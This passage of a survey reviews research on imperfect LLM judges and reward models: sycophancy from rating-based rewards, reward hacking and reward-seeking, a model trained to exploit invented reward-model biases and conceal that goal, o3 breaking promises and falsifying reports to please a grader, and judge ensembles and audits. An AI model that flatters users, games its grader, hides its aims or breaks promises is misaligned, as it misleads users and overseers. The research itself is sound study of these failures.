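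A change in the weight of each reward can reverse what training reinforces, even if no judge changes. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises the predicted user rating by 0.3. If the user rating has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, flattery changes the total by

$$-0.2(1-w) + 0.3w = 0.5w - 0.2.$$

Flattery lowers the model's score by 0.1 points when the user rating has a weight of 0.2, but raises it by 0.05 when the weight is 0.5. The effect changes sign at a weight of 0.4, so an audit of each reward on its own would miss the problem. This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

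OpenAI tested the update before launch, and most results were good. In a trial with a small group, users liked the update, but the trial's measures included thumbs ratings. If users favour agreement in the ratings used for training, they will probably favour it in the trial too, so the trial was a poor check on this error. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users had responded well.

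Users got more balanced answers after OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. This links the flattery to the update as a whole, but does not show how much each change contributed, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when other measurements look good.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

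GPT-4o and the models that often mentioned goblins picked up habits that a reward had favoured. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its judge rewards and do that. It could then exploit errors in the judge that had never earned it a reward, so a developer could not predict its behaviour just by counting the judge's past mistakes.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. In a well-known example of hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might behave as intended, but for the wrong reason. For example, it might decide against faking test results only because a judge would probably notice.

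Some of the evidence for broader learning comes from production environments, the tasks that companies use to train their commercial models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking in these environments. The study found that rewarding models for behaviour their developers did not intend can lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also misbehaves in situations unlike its training. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the judge's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly.

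*Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed. The hack then no longer conflicts with the instructions, so the model is less likely to learn to defy them. Højmark and colleagues note that unwanted behaviour can still carry over to other situations.

Comparing a model before and after it learns to hack shows what the training changed. To attribute the change to the hacking, researchers also need a model with the same amount of training on tasks it could not hack.

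*Emergent misalignment* has also appeared outside companies' own training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with several models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. The most flagrant misbehaviour occurred when researchers introduced the hacks through prompts, but some models that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents misbehaved more often. Models also misbehaved more often when they reasoned about the hack in writing.

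Documents about reward hacking can change a model's behaviour by themselves. In preliminary experiments for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but contained no demonstrations of it. The documents could make hacking more or less common. An experiment that combines such documents with reinforcement learning therefore also needs a control model trained on the documents, with no further training after that.

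### A model taught a list of biases

A direct test of broader learning needs a model that knows about errors it has never been rewarded for exploiting. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a model by training it on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in reward models. They built it for an exercise in which four teams tried to uncover its hidden goal.

*Diff Mining* (2026) quotes several of the biases. Reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, penalise a certain feature of code in the programming language Kotlin, and give higher scores to Spanish answers that mention a colour. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit most of the biases and to hide that it was doing so, but left out a few, including the one about colours, as a test.

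Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on the documents, then had it write several answers to each of a set of chat prompts. Another language model counted the biases that each answer exploited. The researchers paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest, then used DPO to make the high-scoring answers more probable. They left out examples where one of five held-out biases applied.

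The researchers then tested the model on 100 new prompts for each of ten biases, five used in training and the five held out. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often. When they instead trained the model to imitate only the high-scoring answers, the behaviour carried over less well to the held-out biases, perhaps because the contrast with low-scoring answers was missing.

Training had never rewarded the model for mentioning colours in Spanish or for any other held-out bias. Its only information about these biases came from the documents, but rewards for exploiting other biases made it more likely to exploit these too. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only separate habits.

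The model's internal activity gives some further support. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model read the documents about the reward models' biases and when it exploited several of those biases, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it is not specific to pleasing reward models.

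The final stage of training taught the model to hide its goal. Before this stage, the model often admitted under persistent questioning that it exploited reward-model biases. Afterward it almost never admitted this, though it exploited the biases as often as before. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it has learned to exploit its judge.

This experiment shows that broad exploitation is possible, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The model was given a detailed description of every bias, and training rewarded it for exploiting dozens of them. A commercial model has no such list of its own judge's errors, although its training data may describe common ones, such as the preference for long answers.

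### Reversing the grader's preferences

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in models that nobody had taught a list of biases. When the automated judge, which they call a *grader*, rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers had to use cases where the grader rewarded something the developer didn't want.

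They did this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If $f$ is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, the *grader gap* is

$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users do not}) - R(\text{users prefer } f,\ \text{grader does not}),$$

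where $R$ is the share of programs with the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. These described what the grader and users preferred but never how an AI model behaved, so the model could not simply copy an example.

The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They used two parties in each comparison because earlier tests with only one had failed. For instance, a model that learned what EU law required concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want the same thing. Setting two parties against each other prevents this.

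To check the method, they trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and this copy had learned its new preference less well than the others. The method is therefore better at detecting changes than at showing which party a model favours overall.

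The researchers then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack software tests. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour tested | Gap before or early in training | Gap after or late in training |
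|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack tests | Coding style | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack tests | Coding style | 2 | 15 |

In the promise test, a supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model needs the tool to finish a programming task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. It broke its promise 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

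The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour. But learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. A developer could get the same improvement by convincing the model that someone is grading its honesty, but the improvement might not last if the model stopped believing this.

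The gap also grew in a second test, which pressures the model to falsify figures in a regulatory report. For coding style, the average gap across 14 kinds of task rose between the early and late versions whenever the documents set the grader against another party. It changed much less when they set users, leadership and EU law against each other, so later versions of o3 had not simply become more responsive to documents about preferences in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but results were mixed on two other tasks that the researchers examined closely.

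The two copies of each model differ mainly in which party prefers what, so a gap between them is good evidence that information about the grader affects behaviour. The reason the gap grew is less certain. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as longer reasoning that gives the model more chances to recall the documents, and found none that fully accounted for the rise. But they studied only one training run and had none with a different reward to compare it with. They also compared Redwood's hackers only with the original models, so part of the difference could come from reinforcement learning on code in general.

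Even so, the results suggest that the hackers learned more than a single hack. Both models had learned to edit the test files, a hack the documents never mentioned, yet afterwards they followed the grader's preferences about list formatting more closely. The gpt-oss model changed far more than Kimi, which matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss had absorbed the hacking more deeply.

A model's written reasoning does not always reveal this tendency. The early and late versions of o3 differed greatly in the promise test, but in a separate set of tests they discussed graders at similar rates, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and gave an even number.

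Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is stronger evidence than the 5% figure because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

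### No effect in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good test of whether o3's result is typical, because the Allen Institute published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on these versions and did not replicate the effect.

Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to become reward-seeking, or something particular to o3's training may have caused the rise. The method could also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the set-up is poor. Researchers could test the method on Olmo by training a copy to please its grader and checking whether the method detects the change,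 as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

Reinforcement learning seems to affect a related behaviour in Olmo, which is how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. They share the same data and earlier training, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentioned the possibility of a test roughly twice as often. This comparison isolates the effect of longer reinforcement learning better than most company accounts can.

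Reinforcement learning was only one source of this awareness. During pretraining, Olmo almost never mentioned being tested. It mentioned it much more often after training on worked answers, rarely after DPO, and more often again during reinforcement learning. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour to get a better score from the grader, so the result is compatible with vigji's.

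## Whether several judges cancel each other's errors

A developer who cannot find an error-free judge can combine the verdicts of several. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but the members of Yue and Vance's jury mostly made the same ones.

### Separate and shared errors

Suppose nine judges each give the wrong verdict on 30% of answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. Now suppose all nine judges get the same 20% of answers wrong, and each errs independently on 12.5% of the rest. Each judge is still wrong on 30% of answers, but the majority is now wrong on just over 20%, and adding more judges can't bring the majority's error rate below 20%.

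If the errors of $n$ judges have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}{n}.$$

For independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. According to *RoPoLL* (2026), this number levels off at $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so even a thousand such judges would count as no more than 2.3.

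In reinforcement learning, averaging several judges' scores does little to reduce the effect of random errors beyond what training does on its own. The earlier judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Averaging the scores of nine independent copies leaves J at 0.6 and only makes each update less noisy. A majority vote of the nine accepts 99.9% of right answers and 9.9% of wrong ones, which raises J to 0.90.

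Averaging helps more when only one judge has a bias than when all the judges share it. If one judge in nine adds 0.45 points for self-praise, the average reward rises by 0.05, but if all nine add it, the average rises by the full 0.45.

### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two answers.

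For the first three tests, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the two judges' errors in each of the 36 pairs and put the average into the formula.

| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
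| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column makes single judges look better than they would in practice, because Kohli needed the correct labels to find the best one. Without those labels, a developer might pick a judge that performs worse than the panel.

The number of effective votes also depends on the items. Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80 of the 100 people chose. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine judges that choose the second label are counted as sharing an error, although the right label is debatable. On the 179 clearer items, the panel had 2.7 effective votes. But ambiguity can't be the main reason for the low numbers, since RewardBench has fixed correct answers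 and the panel had the fewest effective votes on it.

Errors would also be correlated if some items were harder for everyone. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of it, though items that people find easy can still be hard for language models.

Agreement within the panel is weak evidence that a verdict is right. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the error rate on such items would have been about 0.02%.

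Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

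Other studies find similar dependence but disagree about how useful panels are. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear gain from using the median score of several judges instead of the best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings. Repeated votes from the same model add the least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes instead of one from a small Qwen3 model raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

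### Judges that resemble the trained model

A judge's errors can also overlap with those of the model it scores. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

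Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. In training, a judge similar to the model would tend to reward mistakes the model already makes, much like Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys.

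Judges may cancel fewer of each other's errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. Both studies predate the models that developers use as judges today.

Goel and colleagues also had small models label training data for larger ones on 15 tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where they and the small models made different mistakes. This is only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

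A judge can also favour a model trained on its output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts and trained copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these copies, their "students", against one another. If GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers that same student in 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The *preference leakage score* for the two judges is the mean of this excess and the equivalent excess for Gemini judging its own student.

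| Link between the judge and the source of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series of the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between other models' answers (DPO) | 5.2% |

These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini with a Mistral student. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the bias does not appear with every pair of judges. The last row suggests that a student learns less of what a judge favors from the judge's preference judgments than from text the judge wrote.

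Much of the bias seems to come from style and layout. When another model rewrote the answers to remove either one, a bias score fell from 17.5% to 9% or 10%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking them whether they are biased would not help. A panel could share this bias if its members are related to the source of the data. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from all four model families tested favoured answers from their own family.

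### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers tried panels as a defence against reward hacking before LLM judges became common in training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a larger reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. An ensemble of small reward models almost always beat a single one. Methods of combining the scores that counted disagreement against an answer worked best. In reinforcement learning, however, these methods stopped the true reward from declining only when used with a small drift penalty.

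Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained a model five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on a fixed test. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

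This variety made ensembles useful. The researchers used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the original model's summaries. It preferred the picks 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining, and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining.

The ensembles did not remove errors that all their members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy began to leave out numbers. People had not preferred lists in the data, so the reward models had all made the same error on unfamiliar answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a larger ensemble moves training towards the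 model that best satisfies the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

LLM judges have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, using the average verdict of four models, including the one being trained, as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned to use stock phrases that most of the judges accepted, such as a claim that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

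Giving a single judge some correct answers helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed one judge the correct answer on 1% of the questions, accuracy fell only slightly, and with 10% it stayed stable. Egashira and colleagues' worst collapse took far more checking to prevent, so the share of questions that need reliable answers varies greatly with the error.

### Dropping the answers that judges dispute

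A panel can also use disagreement to decide which answers to learn from. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, propose a method of this kind called RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles). Two judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and the method reads the probability that each judge gives to every rating. From these it calculates judge $j$'s expected rating $E_j$, the variance $V_j$, and the reward

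$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1 + c_2}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}.$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's expected rating is 3 with a variance of 1, so it gets half the weight of the first. The reward is 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a plain average.

If the two ratings of an answer differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the group's undisputed answers. The answer's advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on the update. The table shows scores on HealthBench after training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions.

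| Judge or judges | Combination | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed answers dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped (RaRE) | 36.4% |

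The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone, but RaRE beat the best single judge by 2.5 points. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, which could have favoured models trained with it. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the same answers, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini alone fell to 30.8%, but RaRE still came first with 35.5%.

The gain is less secure than it appears in the table. It depends heavily on the threshold for dropping answers. On half of the HealthBench questions, RaRE scored 36.5% with a threshold of 1.2 points but only 23.5% with a threshold of 1 point, worse than before training. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping disputed answers without weighting by confidence gave 29.5%, lower than using either judge alone. The reported margins of error for HealthBench account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. For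 GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with exact answers, the researchers ran the training five times, and the gain of 0.6 points over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that dropping disputed answers could discard cases where one judge noticed a safety problem that the other missed. In one example from their training logs, the rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the model argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer 4.99, while a newer DeepSeek judge gave it 1.96. DeepSeek had applied the rubric correctly, but the method dropped the answer, so training did nothing to discourage it.

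In four runs with this pair of judges, the method dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers over such disagreements, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers. Dropping them removed many of GPT-4o-mini's lenient ratings, but also DeepSeek's lower ratings of the same answers.

### What each way of combining verdicts removes

If three judges each return 1 or 0, the effect of a mistake depends on how many of them make it and how the developer combines their verdicts.

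| Method | One judge accepts a wrong answer | One judge rejects a right answer | All three make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Reward of 0.33, not 0 | Reward of 0.67, not 1 | Error remains |
| Majority vote | Error removed | Error removed | Error remains |
| Lowest score | Error removed | Reward of 0, not 1 | Error remains |
| Drop disputed answers | Answer ignored | Answer ignored | Error remains |

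Taking the lowest score helps against errors the model could exploit, because the model then has to fool every judge. It would have penalised the answer about bone marrow. But it also passes on any judge's mistakenly low scores, so a single judge that marks down correct answers about the capitals of former states could teach the model to refuse questions about them. A majority vote avoids this if the other judges score those answers correctly.

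None of these methods removes a preference that all the judges share, such as one for lists or confident wording. Removing it takes a different kind of evidence, such as an answer key or a software test, and the developer has to give that evidence enough weight. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one vote in panels that judged code with the result of running tests. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on items the panel had decided by a single vote, but did not rise on the others, because one vote cannot overturn a larger majority. When most judges share an error, the majority is usually large, so a reliable test should overrule the panel instead of counting as one vote.

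## Auditing a judge before training with it

Before paying for a training run, a developer would like to know whether a judge's errors will matter. The usual approach is an *audit*, in which the developer runs the judge on answers whose correct verdicts are known and counts its mistakes. An audit helps only if this count predicts the results of training with the judge.

### Average accuracy

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges that grade against a reference answer. It has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer written by a language model, and at least two people checked every label. The researchers then used several of the judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved the model, while those at 81% or below made it worse.

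| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J | Accuracy on a harder set | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% | Improved |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% | Improved |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% | Got worse |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% | Got worse |

The audit predicted the direction for all four judges, but none of them falls between 81% and 92%, the range where a developer would most need guidance. All four also trained the same small model.

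The harm is surprising because J is positive even for the worst judge. Half of the test answers are right, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Random errors with a positive J should slow learning, not reverse it. Either the weaker judges made systematic errors that the model learned to exploit, or their J was much lower on the model's own answers than on the test. VerifyBench can't show which, and Yan and colleagues say it does not detect reward hacking.

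Average accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. The harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong judges split three to two, and 709 of them are wrong. A judge that rejected everything would score 70.9% on this set, almost as high as Qwen3-4B, yet a model trained with it would learn nothing because every advantage would be zero. Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, beats Qwen3-4B on the harder set with 76.0% but scores only 67.0% on the balanced one.

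The judge also needs the same information in the audit as in training. Without the reference answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on VerifyBench drops from 92.0% to 74.4%.

Above a certain level, more accuracy in a judge may do little to improve training. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 verifiers on about 43,000 labelled answers. All 14 exceeded 95% accuracy on two test sets, one drawn from question collections left out of training. On VerifyBench, three of them scored between 82.5% and 92.0%, still far above Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the training reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

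Training probably removed many of the errors that the audits counted, since models trained with Math-Verify learn to put the final answer in the box it checks. On VerifyBench, Math-Verify also loses most of its points on multiple-choice and text answers, which are rare in mathematics training.

A judge that scores lower on a benchmark can train a better model than a judge that scores higher. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then scored answers on each item, and small programs checked items such as required keywords. The weighted scores determined which answer in each pair was preferred for DPO.

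Specialised reward models judge RewardBench's pairs of answers more accurately than these checklists do. But training with the checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks, while training with the reward models gave mixed results. One reward model, Skywork, ranked fourth on RewardBench at the time. Training with it lowered the model's strictest score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 72.5% to 68.0%. After training with the checklists, the score was 72.6%.

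Three of the five benchmarks test the kind of explicit requirements that a checklist spells out, which explains part of this. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, Skywork did much better than the checklists. The checklists themselves still made a difference. On InFoBench, another test of instructions, training with the same 72-billion-parameter judge lowered the model's score from 78.1% to 76.1% without checklists and raised it to 84.1% with them.

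RewardBench accuracy is a poor guide when training needs a different skill. Among the reward models that Yan and colleagues tested, the one with the highest RewardBench score (93%) picked the right answer in only 63% of VerifyBench's pairs. A reward model built for a specific domain scored lower on RewardBench (82%) but higher on VerifyBench (78%).

### Accurate judges that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even perfect accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy in their sense is the share of answer pairs that a judge ranks correctly, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. The speed of training depends on that distance, which they measure with the *reward variance*:

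$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the model writes independently to the same question.

Suppose a model writes a bad, a fair and a good answer equally often. Judge A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and judge B scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Judge A ranks every pair correctly, but its scores have a variance of only 0.00007. Judge B ranks one pair in three wrong, and its scores have a variance of 0.13, about 1,900 times as much.

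Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. This minimum time is about 12 times as long for judge A as for judge B. Judge B is better for training only for a while, because it eventually pushes the model towards the fair answer instead of the good one.

The best judge also depends on the model being trained, because reward variance is measured only across the answers that model is likely to write. A judge that separates coherent essays from gibberish can help a weak model improve a lot, but it may give nearly the same score to everything a strong model writes.

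The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches small differences in score and should offset some of this effect. Even so, Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory, and that its implications hold for GRPO.

A developer can measure reward variance without correct labels by having the model answer each training question several times and scoring the answers with the judge. Low variance suggests that training will be slow, but high variance doesn't prove that the judge is good, because a phrase that the judge always passes also creates variance.

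### Which answers a checker gets wrong

An audit can also count errors separately for each kind of answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, did this for four versions of common mathematics checkers without any human labels. The method rewrites a right answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. If the checker rejects the new version, it has made an error. Other rewrites change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, and the checker makes an error if it accepts them. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from 4,990 answers and 43 kinds of rewrite.

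| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Comparison of text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation (74%) |

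The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the equivalent answers, so a checker's errors are hard to predict from its name without also knowing its settings. Breaking the errors down by cause is also more useful than reporting totals, because errors caused by a final full stop are far easier to fix than those caused by the limits of a program's algebra.

The second checker in the table also had a false positive that an average would hide. It accepts numbers within 0.01% of the key, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate on these answers, 16%, is just the share of them whose key was 10,000 or more.

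Xin trained no models, so we don't yet know whether the audit predicts damage. The 41-point spread between checkers probably overstates how much they would differ in training, since a model can easily learn to leave out a full stop. But models can't always adapt to a checker's errors, and the checker that Xu and colleagues used kept rejecting right answers throughout training.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared an audit with the training that followed. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. These tests are *leaky*, meaning they let some wrong programs through. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance to avoid choosing them to suit the results.

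Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for each problem. A problem's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. Zhang then trained five copies of the model on 250 problems with the original tests as the reward, and five more with the extra tests.

The audit predicted which problems would produce false positives during training. The rank correlation between a problem's leakiness before training and its false positives during training was 0.80, and in two other model families it was 0.81 and 0.70. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

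But the false positives did little measurable harm to the models' performance. After 400 steps, the models trained on the leaky tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems than those trained on the extra tests, and Zhang's analysis put the upper limit of the gap at 0.75 points. The leaky tests did inflate the training reward by 8.4 points, so a developer who took that reward as a measure of skill would have overestimated the model.

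One reason is that the leaky tests usually accept correct programs as well, so J is rarely negative, unlike with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys. The wrong programs also had no common trigger for the model to learn, and all 55 in the largest group of persistent errors were different. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of false positives did not grow, even in 800-step runs with two of the model families.

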